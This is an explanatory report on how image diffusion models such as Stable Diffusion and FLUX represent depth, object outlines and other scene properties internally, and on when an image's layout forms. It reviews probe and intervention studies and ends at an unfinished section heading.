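# Scene structure inside image diffusion models, and the order in which an image takes shape

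## How a diffusion model makes an image, and how its insides are examined

A diffusion model is a neural network that makes an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Stable Diffusion and FLUX, two families of image generators, work this way, using a written prompt to steer the result. The networks learn from flat pictures and captions, without labels for how far away anything is or where one object ends and the next begins. Researchers have nevertheless recovered depth, object outlines and other properties of the scene from the networks' activations (the numbers that the layers compute on the way to an output). They have also found that the composition of an image usually settles before its details do. Opinions differ on how significant these findings are, and the disagreement often depends on details of how the process runs.

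### Adding noise and taking it away

To make a training example, take a clean image x_0, draw one random number from a normal distribution for every pixel, and mix the two:

x_t = a(t)·x_0 + s(t)·ε

Here ε is the noise, a(t) sets how much of the image survives, and s(t) sets how strong the noise is. In this report, the noise level t runs from 0 for the clean image to 1 for pure noise. Generation starts from pure noise, so "early" steps are those near t = 1 and "late" steps are those near t = 0. The literature has no fixed convention for t. *Chameleon* (2026), a paper on inserting objects into pictures, describes FLUX with t running the other way, so values of t from different papers are comparable only after conversion.

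This gradual corruption is the forward process, and it involves no learning. Most later work builds on the form in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which rescales pixel values from the usual 0–255 to the range −1 to 1, uses 1,000 noise levels and chooses a and s so that a² + s² = 1. Many newer models use a straight line between image and noise, with a = 1 − t and s = t, which is called rectified flow or flow matching. The formula above covers both forms.

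Each training step draws an image x_0, a noise level t and some noise ε. The network receives x_t and t and predicts the noise, and its weights are adjusted to shrink the squared difference between the prediction ε̂ and ε. Straight-line models predict the "velocity" ε − x_0 instead, but since x_t is also available, either prediction can be converted into the other. The choice still affects how well training goes. Ho and his co-authors got worse pictures when they tried predicting the clean image directly.

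Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler, the program that carries out the steps, starts from pure noise, uses the network to predict the noise, removes a small part of the predicted noise and repeats. Ho and colleagues' sampler also adds a little fresh noise after every step except the last. Other samplers are deterministic, so the same starting noise and prompt always yield the same image. Researchers can therefore change one thing partway through and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

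Running the diffusion process on full-size images takes a lot of computation. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the process into a compressed space. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, turns the image into a smaller grid of numbers called the latent. The diffusion model works only on latents, and the autoencoder's second half turns the finished latent back into pixels. In a typical set-up, given as an example in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a 256 × 256 image becomes a 32 × 32 grid with four numbers in each cell. This reduces 196,608 numbers to 4,096, and each cell stands for a patch of 8 × 8 pixels. Everything said above about x_0 and x_t still applies, with latents in place of images.

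### The noisy latent and the clean estimate

At any step one can ask what finished image the network's output implies. Solving the mixing formula for x_0, and putting the predicted noise where the true noise was, gives the clean estimate:

x̂_0 = (x_t − s·ε̂) / a

In a model that works directly on pixels, suppose one pixel's true value is 0.5, a light grey (about 191 on the 0–255 scale). If a = 0.6, s = 0.8 and the noise drawn for this pixel is −1, its noisy value is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.5, a dark grey (about 64). If the network predicts noise of −0.85, the clean estimate is (−0.5 + 0.68) / 0.6 = 0.3, or about 166. So at the same step, the pixel is dark in the noisy image and fairly light in the clean estimate.

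Because the formula divides by a, it multiplies any error in the predicted noise by s/a. An error of 0.15 therefore became an error of 0.2 in the estimate. On the straight-line schedule at t = 0.9, that factor is 9.

The decoded noisy latent and the clean estimate are two pictures of the same step, and they are easy to confuse. Some later disagreements about when a layout "appears" arose because researchers looked at different ones. Near the start of generation, the decoded latent looks like static, while the clean estimate is a blurry picture that may already have a light area at the top and a dark mass in the middle. Ho and colleagues tracked the clean estimate through generation and reported that large-scale features appeared first and details last.

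Some of the blur in the clean estimate comes from the training objective. The estimate that minimises squared error is the mean of all the clean images that could have produced x_t, weighted by their probability. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a perfect network would therefore give blurry estimates at high noise. If half of the compatible images have a dog on the left and half have it on the right, the mean has a faint smudge on each side instead of a recognisable dog. This is also why generation needs multiple steps. A single jump from noise to the clean estimate would land on the average, whereas moving a small way towards it and then predicting again lets the process end at one particular image.

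A third way to read the network's output is as the *score*, which most of the mathematical work on diffusion uses. At each noise level some noisy images are more probable than others. The score is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability density, in other words the direction in which to change x_t so that it becomes more probable fastest. A result called Tweedie's formula, which Lai and colleagues set out, links it to the average just described:

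a · (mean of x_0 given x_t) = x_t + s² · score

Together with the formula for the clean estimate, this implies that the score is approximately −ε̂/s. For the pixel above, that is 0.85/0.8, or about 1.06. It is positive, so a brighter pixel would be more probable. Given x_t and t, the predicted noise, clean estimate and score can each be computed from any one of the others.

### The networks that do the denoising

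Nearly all the research on scene structure has been done on two network designs. The older is the U-Net, built mainly on convolutions, which combine each position with its near neighbours. Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the grid in stages, so that each position summarises a larger area. The coarsest grid, in the middle, is called the bottleneck, and the second half, the decoder, enlarges the grid again. Skip connections copy fine detail from each encoder stage straight to the matching decoder stage, so the name "bottleneck" is slightly misleading, since information can bypass it. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting activations as ranging from texture in the shallow layers to more abstract content in the deep ones.

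The newer design is the diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent into square patches, turns each into a list of numbers (a token) and processes all tokens together. *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers* (2022) showed that it could replace the U-Net and that image quality improved steadily as the network used more computation. Apart from a position code attached to each token, nothing in the design specifies which patches are neighbours; as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* puts it, "all spatial structure is learned from data". Convolutions favour smooth, connected regions even before training, so an object outline found inside a U-Net is partly due to the design. The design explains less in a transformer, although the autoencoder that supplies the latents is usually still convolutional.

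Both designs use attention, a kind of layer that lets distant positions exchange information. In *self-attention*, the layer computes for each image position a set of weights over all the positions, then updates that position with a weighted average of information from them. This lets two distant ends of a table edge affect each other within one layer. In *cross-attention*, the weights are over the words of the prompt, so each word has a map of how strongly each image position draws on it. These maps can show where objects are. In an example from *A-STAR* (2023), a paper on prompts that name several things, the maps for "cat" and "bird" highlight the places where the two animals appear. Stable Diffusion 3 combines both kinds of attention in a joint layer over image and text tokens.

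Prompts also act through *classifier-free guidance*, an adjustment made at every step. The network makes one prediction with the prompt and one without, and the sampler exaggerates the difference. In the notation of Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Concurrence of Symmetry Breaking and Nonlocality Phase Transitions in Diffusion Models*, with noise predictions in place of scores:

guided ε̂ = ε̂(without prompt) + w · (ε̂(with prompt) − ε̂(without prompt))

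At w = 1 the guided prediction is the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values push it further in the prompt's direction. Suppose the prediction of −0.85 in the pixel example was made with the prompt, and the prediction without it was −0.80. With w = 5 the guided value is −1.05, and the clean estimate rises from 0.3 to about 0.57. A guided clean estimate is therefore not the average over compatible images, and it can look more definite than the unguided estimate at the same step. Anyone using guided estimates to judge when the composition forms has to account for this effect.

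*oboro* (2025), a report on a text-to-image model trained with limited data, lists Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as U-Nets and Stable Diffusion 3 as a diffusion transformer. FLUX.1-dev, an open model from 2024, is a transformer that works on autoencoder latents and is trained by flow matching. By October 2026, *MiniDog* (2026), which describes training a dog-picture generator on four consumer graphics cards, treats the transformer as the typical choice and calls U-Nets "legacy". The best-known finding of depth in Stable Diffusion comes from a U-Net version, so applying it to current models requires separate evidence.

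### Probes, interventions and tests of outputs

A *linear probe* is a small readout that researchers fit to a network without changing the network itself. To look for depth, they run the model on many images and record the list of activations h at each position, at a chosen layer and step. They then fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b comes as close as possible to the depth at that position, and check the fit on images they didn't use for fitting. They keep the readout simple so that it can do little computation itself. If a weighted sum recovers depth, the activations held depth in a fairly direct form, though the model may not use it. Activations differ between layers and steps, and Xu and colleagues note that a diffusion model's representations are spread over layers, steps and even the separate heads of an attention layer. Failing to find depth in one place is therefore weak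 evidence that it is absent elsewhere in the network.

In an *intervention*, researchers change activations while the image is forming and check whether the image changes as predicted. To test depth, they could alter the activations that a probe classifies as "near" until the probe classifies them as "far", then let the run finish and see whether the object has moved back. Some interventions are much less targeted. Zhang and colleagues limited each image patch's attention to a window around it in two trained diffusion transformers, without retraining them, to measure how much the score depended on distant parts of the picture. They acknowledge that this limit does not fully block distant information, which can still travel further than one window by passing through several layers.

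*Behavioural tests* leave the inside alone and examine what comes out. A tester may check whether shadows and vanishing points in generated pictures agree with one another, or may noise an existing image to a chosen level t, denoise it again, and have a classifier report whether the subject is still the same. Tests of this sort work on models whose weights are not public. Their weakness is that many different internal mechanisms could yield the same correct picture. (Terminology varies here as well: Zhang and colleagues use "probe" for any measurement, including the noise-and-denoise test, whereas here it always means a fitted readout.)

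### Why depth or objects should be represented at all

The training loss measures the error in the predicted noise for each number in a flat grid. Even a perfect representation of the room in a photograph lowers the loss only if it improves the noise prediction.

Representing the structure of a scene might well help a diffusion model remove noise. Dieleman points out in *Perspectives on diffusion* that removing noise well requires learning about the distribution of clean data. Photographs have regularities that come from the three-dimensional scenes they show: floor tiles shrink with distance, nearer objects hide parts of farther ones, and shading follows the direction of the light. When the noise is slight, neighbouring pixels are nearly enough to restore a damaged one, but heavy noise damages the neighbours too, so a good prediction has to draw on regularities that span the picture. An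 internal quantity that tracks distance, or marks which positions belong to one object, could be an efficient way to use many of these regularities at once.

But a network might also lower the loss just as far by learning enough two-dimensional regularities (texture gets finer towards the horizon, sharp regions tend to sit in front of blurred ones), without representing distance internally. The usual architecture does not rule this out. Dieleman observes that diffusion networks typically lack the narrow passage that older denoising autoencoders used to force a compact description of the input. Because the loss does not determine which kind of solution training finds, researchers examine the inside of the network.

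The phrase "trained only to remove noise from pictures" does not fit every diffusion model exactly. Text-to-image models also receive captions, which name objects and sometimes give their locations. Some recent training recipes add a second objective, representation alignment, which trains the diffusion model's middle layers to produce features similar to those of a separate, already trained vision network such as DINOv2. Xu and colleagues report that the first such method sped up the training of one transformer more than seventeenfold. Depth information in the activations of a model trained this way might have come from the vision network, so evidence about what denoising alone produces has to come from models trained without such a network.

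## Depth and salient objects in Stable Diffusion

The best-known evidence that an image generator represents depth internally comes from *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023). The researchers tested whether the activations of Stable Diffusion v1.4, a U-Net model trained on captioned pictures without depth maps, contain the geometry of the scene it is drawing, and whether the finished picture depends on those activations. Image generators have changed a good deal since then, but the study is still worth following closely because it used the same linear probes first to find depth and then to change it.

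### A test set made of generated pictures

Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, each from a different prompt and different starting noise, in 15 denoising steps. The prompts came from LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of captioned images also used to fine-tune the model. Using generated pictures instead of photographs let them record the model's activations at every step of generation and compare them with the final picture.

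A generated picture has no measured depth, so the labels had to come from other networks. MiDaS, which estimates depth from a single image, produced a depth map of every finished picture. TRACER, which detects salient objects, produced a mask that marks each pixel as object or background. The mask is in effect a depth map with two levels. It suits the many generated pictures that have a sharp subject in front of a blurred background, like portraits taken with a wide aperture.

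They then discarded pictures that had explicit sexual or violent content, were visibly corrupted (about a tenth), had almost no depth (black-and-white comic art, for example), or contained no object that TRACER could find. They fitted the probes on 246 of the remaining 617 pictures and tested them on the other 371. The sample is small, and the filtering also limits how far the result generalizes, because garbled or flat pictures are the ones in which a depth representation might be missing or wrong. The scores therefore describe the activations when generation has gone well, and do not measure how often it does.

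### What the probes compute

Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 16 self-attention layers. Chen and colleagues fitted a separate probe for each layer at each of the 15 steps, which makes 240 probes for depth and another 240 for the mask. At a given layer and step, the activations h form a small grid with c numbers at each position. The two probes are:

depth map = Enlarge(W·h)

object mask = Softmax(Enlarge(W·h))

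"Enlarge" interpolates the small grid up to 512 × 512 pixels. For depth, W is a single row of c weights. For the mask, it has two rows, which give scores for "object" and "background", and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Since c is 320, 640 or 1,280 depending on the layer, a depth probe has at most 1,280 weights. It applies the same weights to each position separately, so it cannot work out depth by comparing a region with its surroundings. The diffusion model must already have made any such comparison that is needed.

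The score for the mask is the *Dice coefficient*, twice the area that two masks share divided by the sum of their areas:

Dice = 2 × overlap / (area of mask A + area of mask B)

The Dice score is 1 for identical masks and 0 for masks that do not overlap. If TRACER marks 40,000 pixels as a chair, a probe marks 50,000, and 36,000 of these coincide, Dice is 2 × 36,000 / (40,000 + 50,000), or 0.8. Depth is scored by *root mean squared error* (RMSE), where lower is better. RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the probe's depth and the label at each pixel.

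The RMSE figures have no physical unit because MiDaS supplies only relative depth. Its map of a living room can show that the armchair is nearer than the wall, but not that it is two metres away. The values are also inverse distances. On such a scale, objects at 1 and 2 metres differ by 0.5, whereas objects at 10 and 11 metres differ by less than 0.01. A probe's score therefore depends mostly on how accurately it predicts the foreground. Because the labels are MiDaS's estimates, a probe that matches them perfectly also reproduces MiDaS's mistakes.

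### The scores

| Activations that the probe read | Dice for the mask (higher is better) | RMSE for depth (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion, step 5 of 15 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion, step 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder, step 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder, step 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Randomised network, step 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The randomised network has the same architecture as Stable Diffusion but untrained weights, and the table gives the best scores that Chen and colleagues got from it. Probes with many inputs can find accidental patterns, so a baseline like this is essential. Compared with it, probes on the trained network halve the depth error and almost triple the Dice score, so they depend on something the network learned in training. The masks also look right in detail, and some follow people's limbs and the legs of chairs, even though the grid that the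 probe reads is only a sixteenth as wide and as high as the picture.

The autoencoder rows come from a check on whether the latents already hold depth in a readable form, which would leave the diffusion model with nothing to add. Chen and colleagues probed a self-attention layer of the autoencoder. Given the finished latent, a probe could read the mask from that layer fairly well, but its depth error of 0.84 was not far below the untrained network's. So the diffusion model's activations hold depth in a more direct form than the autoencoder's do, even at the end of the run.

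Depth was easiest to read from the decoder, the second half of the U-Net. At the last step, the lowest listed error was 0.47 in the decoder, compared with 0.52 in the encoder and 0.59 at the bottleneck. Convolutional layers generally did worse than self-attention layers, and improved only where the grid had shrunk to 8 × 8 positions, so that a 3 × 3 filter covered a large part of the image. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that encoding depth requires access to the whole image, which self-attention provides at any grid size.

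Penalising the depth probes for abrupt changes between neighbouring positions, a common aid in depth estimation, made the probes slightly worse. Each position on a 16 × 16 grid covers a region 32 pixels wide, and depth often changes abruptly between regions of that size.

### How early depth appears

Both scores rose steeply over the first five steps and changed little afterwards. In one example, a probe outlined the salient object at step 2. In another, the depth map of a hotel room had settled by step 5. Chen and colleagues compared these readouts with the partly denoised pictures from the same steps. TRACER could not find the object in the noisy pictures, and MiDaS failed on the hotel room until step 11. Chen and colleagues concluded that depth develops inside the network while the image still looks extremely noisy to a person.

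The comparison favours the probes because the researchers decoded the noisy latent at each step to make the pictures they showed to viewers and fed to MiDaS and TRACER. The clean estimate from the same step would be a fairer baseline. The autoencoder's poor scores at step 5 have the same weakness, since its training did not prepare it for very noisy latents. The probe's own scores at step 5 still show that the activations already determine much of the final layout, but not whether they reveal more of it than the best picture one could extract from the network at that step.

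### Moving an object by changing activations

High scores do not settle whether the network uses what the probes read, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge on their project page. But a probe does pick out an axis in the space of activations, along which "near" shades into "far". Their test was to shift the activations along that axis and see whether the picture followed. For the salient object, it ran as follows:

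1. Generate a picture normally and take its TRACER mask.
2. Shift the mask by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally, and by 90 to 120 pixels vertically, in random directions. The shifted mask is the target.
3. Start the run again with the same prompt, starting noise, random seed and weights.
4. When a chosen layer has computed its activations, hold them back and let the probe predict a mask from them.
5. Measure how far this prediction is from the target, and compute in which direction to change the activations so that the gap shrinks. Repeat until the prediction matches the target. The probe's own weights stay fixed.
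6. Put the changed activations back and let the run continue. Later layers and later steps now work from the altered state.
7. Run TRACER on the new picture and compare its mask with the target.

The direction in step 5 is the gradient of the probe's error L with respect to the activations:

g = ∂L(probe(h), target) / ∂h

Moving h against g makes the prediction more like the target. For a linear probe, g at each position is a combination of the probe's own weights, so the change runs along the axis that the probe found. (This holds only roughly in practice, because the optimiser they used, Adam, rescales every number separately.)

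For the mask, Chen and colleagues changed the decoder's self-attention layers during the first five steps. For depth, they shifted the MiDaS map by the same distances, filled the gap at the edges with the nearest values, and changed all self-attention layers during the first three steps. They used five different shifts for each of the 371 test pictures, for a total of 1,855 runs per property.

The median Dice score between the target mask and the object in the new picture was 0.69. With no change to the picture, it would have been 0.46, because the shifted mask partly overlaps the object's original position. The median depth error was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for no change. In the examples, the network redraws the object in the new position and adapts the rest of the picture. Moving the target a little at a time produced a sequence in which a motorbike travels across the scene, with the same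 prompt and starting noise in every frame.

These results are much better evidence that the network uses its activations in this way than any probe score could be. But they are uneven, with half the runs scoring below the median overlap of 0.69, and the baseline of 0.46 is high for an object that has supposedly not moved. The paper's summary of the scores covers 1,851 of the 1,855 mask runs and doesn't explain the missing four. TRACER and MiDaS were used both to supply the targets and to score the results, so any quirk in their output affects both. The baseline is the original picture, so it doesn't show what an equally large change in a random direction would have done. A random change could damage the picture, but it is hard to see how it would move the object to the target position.

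Interventions late in the run could not move the object effectively, even though the probes predicted its position most accurately then. Extending the intervention beyond the first five steps for the mask, or the first three for depth, added almost nothing. An object's position therefore seems open to change only near the start of generation, and a high probe score late in the run is weak evidence that the activations still control the layout.

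The depth result also does not establish that the axis represents distance in particular. The target depth maps were shifted horizontally and vertically, which moves the scene within the frame but brings nothing nearer or farther away. A network could therefore achieve the improvement from 1.02 to 0.63 by moving objects in two dimensions.

Only a smaller experiment in the paper's appendix changed distance itself. Chen and colleagues copied an object's part of the depth map to another spot, which made a second object appear there in the generated picture. They then edited the map to push the new object progressively farther back. In the pictures it receded, and in some cases it also blurred, like the background behind a subject in focus. In one example it shrank as well, but they had scaled it down in the edited map to keep the perspective consistent. Each edit needed manual work on the depth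 map, and for this experiment, which bears most directly on depth, they report only a handful of pictures and no scores.

### Depth in pixel-space models

*DAG* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2022) independently found depth in diffusion models at about the same time. It studied two U-Nets that operate directly on pixels, one trained on photographs of bedrooms and the other on photographs of churches. A three-layer network predicted the depth at each pixel from the noise level and that pixel's activations in several decoder blocks. The labels again came from an existing depth estimator. Using a thousand labelled images instead of a hundred improved accuracy only marginally.

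This readout is nonlinear, so its success is weaker evidence about how the activations encode depth. Chen and colleagues stress this difference, since they needed only a weighted sum. However, Kim and colleagues used models that take no written prompt, so information about what was in the scene and where could not have come from a caption.

The two studies agree that depth becomes readable fairly early but differ on exactly when. Kim and colleagues found nothing useful in the noisiest fifth of the process (t of 0.8 and above) and left it out of the readout's training. If the 15 steps in the Stable Diffusion study were evenly spaced, step 5 falls at a t of about 0.7, which is consistent with that result. But the first three steps, in which the depth intervention worked, all lie above 0.8. This gap is weak evidence of a real difference, because a prompt may settle part of the layout sooner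 and the models mix image and noise in different proportions at the same t.

Kim and colleagues wanted depth readouts mainly to improve the geometry of generated pictures. During sampling, they estimated depth twice, once from five decoder blocks and once from a single block, and nudged the noisy image so that the poorer estimate moved towards the better one. They also used a second diffusion model, trained on depth maps, to nudge the estimated depth towards maps that were plausible under that model. To score the results, they adapted FID, a standard measure that compares the statistics of generated and real pictures, where lower is better. Their version, dFID, compares estimated depth maps instead.

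For bedrooms, the two nudges together lowered dFID from 15.71 to 13.93. For churches the gain was slight, from 17.69 to 17.31. The ordinary FID for bedrooms got worse, rising from 6.72 to 7.59. Kim and colleagues see this as proof that FID misses geometry, but it could also happen if the guidance improved the depth maps while making the pictures somewhat worse. Most of the gain for bedrooms came from the extra depth model. The first nudge alone, which relies only on depth read from the image model, reached 15.27. Since both nudges act on the noisy image and not on chosen activations, the experiment cannot show that the network itself uses the depth that the readout found.

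### Repetitions and newer models

A group at the University of California, San Diego, has repeated the probes on the same version of Stable Diffusion. Kulkarni, Tsai and colleagues, in *From Pixels to Pictures*, used 617 pictures, the same number as in the original study, so the two sets may well be the same. They again obtained a Dice score of 0.85. For depth they measured rank correlation, which asks only whether the pixels come in the right order from near to far and so suits relative depth better than RMSE does. It was 0.71, where 1 would be a perfect match. (They also give a linear correlation, but it is 0.74 in their table and 0.84 in their text.)

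In their examples, the mask and the depth map became recognisable at step 3 of 15, while MiDaS and TRACER needed until about step 10. These two models again received noisy pictures, which handicap a network. In a side experiment, Kulkarni and colleagues gave the image classifier VGG-16 the pictures from a run with the prompt "orange fruit". Its top guess was a dishrag for the first five steps, and it recognised the orange only at step 11. They left repeating the intervention to future work.

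No published study appears to have repeated both the linear depth probe and the depth intervention on a diffusion transformer. The closest is *MMDiff* (2026), which decodes depth and salient objects from the frozen activations of FLUX.1-dev. It uses activations from four layers at four noise levels, and trains its decoders on a small set of annotated real images. The decoders for depth, salient objects and a third task have about 36 million adjustable weights in total, compared with at most 1,280 for a depth probe on Stable Diffusion. They can also combine information from different parts of the picture. The result therefore shows that depth can be recovered from a transformer's activations, but not whether a weighted sum would be enough to recover it.

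The evidence that transformers mark where objects are is more direct. *Seg4Diff* (2025) reports that certain layers separate the objects in a picture especially well, including layer 9 in Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 and layers 12 and 17 in FLUX.1-dev. *Stitch* (2025) narrows this down to single attention heads. In FLUX, one head in block 14 already indicates an object's location at step 10 of 50, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image, another text-to-image transformer, have comparable heads. This resembles the early masks in Stable Diffusion v1.4. However, an outline contains no information about distance, so these results extend only the salient-object part of the 2023 finding to transformers.

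Anyone who repeats the depth probe on a transformer will have to choose the layer and the step carefully. *No Other Representation Component Is Needed* (2025) used linear probes to measure the general quality of the representations in two diffusion transformers, DiT and SiT, and found that it improved in deeper blocks and at lower noise. Scene properties may not follow such a regular pattern. In *MAVISEG* (2026), a method for outlining objects with diffusion transformers, accuracy varied sharply from one deep block to the next on the same input. Early steps carried the coarse layout and later steps carried the detail inside objects, so the method averages over several steps and avoids the earliest and latest ones.

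## Probes for surface normals, lighting, materials and other scene properties

Depth maps belong to a larger family. In 1978 the computer-vision researchers Barrow and Tenenbaum coined the term *intrinsic images* for maps that record, at every pixel, some characteristic of the surface visible there. Take a white mug on a table beside a window:

- *Depth* is the distance from the camera. The mug is nearer than the wall behind it.
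- A *surface normal* is the direction in which a surface faces. The table top faces upwards, and the side of the mug faces a slightly different way at each point around its curve.
- *Albedo* is the surface's own colour, whatever the light. The mug is equally white all the way round.
- *Shading* is the effect of the light. The mug is bright towards the window and dim on the far side.

For matt surfaces, a pixel's brightness is roughly albedo multiplied by shading, so neither can be determined from a single pixel. A white patch that reflects 80% of the light has a brightness of 0.4 under half-strength light, and so does a grey patch that reflects 40% under full light. Telling the two patches apart requires information from their surroundings.

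### Questions about pairs of regions

Chen and colleagues probed generated pictures, using labels from other networks. In *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding* (2023), Zhan, Zheng and colleagues instead used real photographs with existing annotations. They posed seven yes-or-no questions about pairs of marked regions, such as whether a sheet of paper rests on a particular table.

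For each photograph, they added noise at a chosen level t and ran Stable Diffusion's U-Net on the result with an empty prompt, averaging the activations over eight draws of noise. They then averaged the activations within each region, which gives one list of numbers per region, v_A and v_B. The readout is a linear classifier:

answer = sign(w·v + b)

For most questions, v is |v_A − v_B|, the absolute difference in each number. For support and depth, where swapping the regions changes the answer, v is v_A − v_B. Each question had 400 photographs for fitting the classifier and another 100 for choosing among 50 noise levels and eight stages of the U-Net. The final scores come from 160 to 1,000 further photographs.

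The same test was also run on four other networks. OpenCLIP was trained to match pictures with captions. DINOv1 and DINOv2 are self-supervised encoders, which learn features from pictures without labels or captions. VQGAN is a generator that builds a picture piece by piece. The score is the AUC, the percentage chance that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50.

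| Question about regions A and B | OpenCLIP | DINOv1 | DINOv2 | VQGAN | Stable Diffusion | Its best t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the same plane? | 92.3 | 91.4 | 94.5 | 81.3 | 96.3 | 0.36 |
| In perpendicular planes? | 71.8 | 71.3 | 82.1 | 62.0 | 86.0 | 0.16 |
| Same material? | 78.7 | 78.8 | 83.5 | 65.5 | 83.6 | 0.02 |
| Does B support A? | 90.6 | 90.8 | 92.8 | 84.1 | 92.1 | 0.12 |
| An object and its own shadow? | 94.9 | 92.2 | 95.8 | 89.0 | 95.4 | 0.16 |
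| Separated parts of one object? | 81.2 | 79.9 | 84.4 | 78.4 | 84.8 | 0.18 |
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.2 | 97.1 | 99.7 | 91.8 | 99.6 | 0.06 |

Support and shadows are new topics compared with depth and outlines, and Stable Diffusion does well on both. But some of the high scores may be easy to reach. Zhan and colleagues compare the networks only with random guessing, not with an untrained network or a readout of position alone. Position could give many correct answers, since a shadow usually lies next to its object and the lower of two regions in an indoor photograph is usually the nearer one. The depth question was also easy by design, because one region had to be at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. The differences between networks are therefore more informative than the scores.

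### Material, occlusion and perpendicular planes

Stable Diffusion scored lowest on material (83.6) and occlusion, the question about separated parts (84.8). Zhan and colleagues suggest that the network either models these properties poorly or represents them in a form that a linear readout cannot recover.

A shortage of training data could also have lowered the score for material. The classifier scored 87.6 on its training pairs and 81.5 on the validation pairs, the widest gap among the seven questions, so training on more than 400 photographs might have helped. Some of the labels are also surprising. For example, two framed paintings count as the same material because glass covers both.

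The occlusion question is whether two separate visible pieces, such as two parts of a sofa with something in front of it, belong to the same object. So a low score does not mean that the activations lack information about which object is in front. Zhan and colleagues note that joining such pieces is difficult even for Segment Anything, a large model built to outline objects.

Images generated by Stable Diffusion suggest that the weakness is partly real. When Zhan and colleagues used it to fill in masked parts of photographs, it blurred the boundary between two materials in one image, and in another it gave a cat a new tail instead of connecting the visible tail to the body. These examples were hand-picked, and the model filled in other similar images correctly.

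Zhan and colleagues list scene geometry as one of the model's strengths, but its score for perpendicular planes, 86.0, is barely higher than its score for occlusion. The linear classifier used as the readout may be part of the reason, because it has trouble picking out the middle of a range. Perpendicular surfaces fall in the middle, since they differ in direction more than parallel surfaces but less than surfaces that face each other.

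### Offsets that turn a StyleGAN picture into a map

Intrinsic images also turn up in a generator that does not work by removing noise. StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network (GAN): it learns by competing with a second network that tries to tell its pictures from real ones. It turns a latent code w into a picture G(w) in a single pass. Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023), in *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, looked for a fixed change to the code that would make StyleGAN output a map of the scene instead of the scene itself:

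G(w + d) ≈ intrinsic image of G(w)

Each property has its own offset d, which has to work for every picture. The method kept StyleGAN's weights fixed and searched for the offset that best reproduced the maps from existing estimators. The search typically used about 2,000 generated scenes, although 200 were often enough.

Searches in StyleGAN found offsets for normals, depth, albedo, shading and the outlines of objects such as lamps. Albedo and shading were searched for separately, but multiplying the two resulting maps reproduced the original image more accurately than multiplying the maps from the estimator that had guided the searches. StyleGAN's maps also changed little with lighting. Across 16 lighting conditions, existing estimators' normals shifted by about 8 degrees on average, while StyleGAN's shifted less.

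StyleGAN's depth maps had an error of 0.102 against the reference, compared with 0.124 or more for several dedicated estimators. The comparison favors StyleGAN, because the search had fitted the offset to the same reference. StyleGAN did worse than the dedicated estimators on surface normals despite this advantage.

Bhattad and colleagues also tested whether an offset could produce an arbitrary transformation by searching for one that swaps the left and right halves of a picture. They found none. A local operation with no physical meaning, such as inverting the colours, would have been a stricter control. The method works only on StyleGAN's own pictures, because existing techniques for finding the code of a real photograph do not preserve the effect of the offsets.

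### Recovering maps with small adapters

Nobody had found a comparable set of offsets in diffusion models. Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, therefore turned to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which works on several kinds of generator. LoRA keeps a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, U and V:

output = W·a + U·V·a

Here, a is the layer's input, which V reduces to a few numbers (eight in most of their experiments) and U expands again. For a layer with 1,280 inputs and 1,280 outputs, W has about 1.6 million weights, while U and V together have 20,480. Training adjusts only U and V, and one of them starts at zero so that the network initially behaves as before.

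Du and colleagues added adapters, totaling 0.17% of the model's weights, to the attention layers of Stable Diffusion. The adapted U-Net takes a photograph instead of a noisy latent and produces a map of one scene property in a single pass, and the usual autoencoder decodes that map into an image. Each property has its own adapter, trained on labels that again come from existing estimators.

They tested the normals on DIODE, a set of real photographs with measured geometry. The table gives the average angle between the predicted and true normals, in degrees.

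| Labelled images | 250 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 29.10 | 28.45 | 28.52 | 28.22 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 34.40 | 25.19 | 28.03 | 27.39 |
| LoRA | 27.73 | 22.22 | 20.31 | 21.26 |

Du and colleagues emphasise that 250 labelled images are enough to get recognisable normals. But with 250 images, LoRA's lead over the linear probe is less than 1.5 degrees, and most of its advantage comes with 1,000 images or more. The linear probe hardly improves with extra data. Du and colleagues take this as a sign that information about normals is spread over many layers, so a probe of one layer misses it. Alternatively, the adapters may compute part of the answer themselves, since they alter the activations throughout the network.

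To see how much the adapters could do alone, Du and colleagues trained them in the same way on a U-Net with random weights. This failed to produce usable normals, so the recovery depends on what the network learned from generating pictures. The control doesn't show whether the network already held a map of the normals or only had features that make one easy to learn. Du and colleagues say it remains unclear how generators use this information when making a picture.

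Recovery also depended on the generator. VQGAN, trained on faces, gave only rough normals and depth. The clear failure was StyleGAN-XL trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. Its normals and depth showed basic shapes with many artefacts, and its albedo and shading could not be recovered. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the model's images, and argue that better generators yield better maps. Across three face generators, the error in the normals falls from 19.97 to 15.28 degrees as FID improves from 9.6 to 2.19. But this is a small sample, and the shading error rises slightly, from 0.0106 to 0.0125.

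### Early steps in a video model

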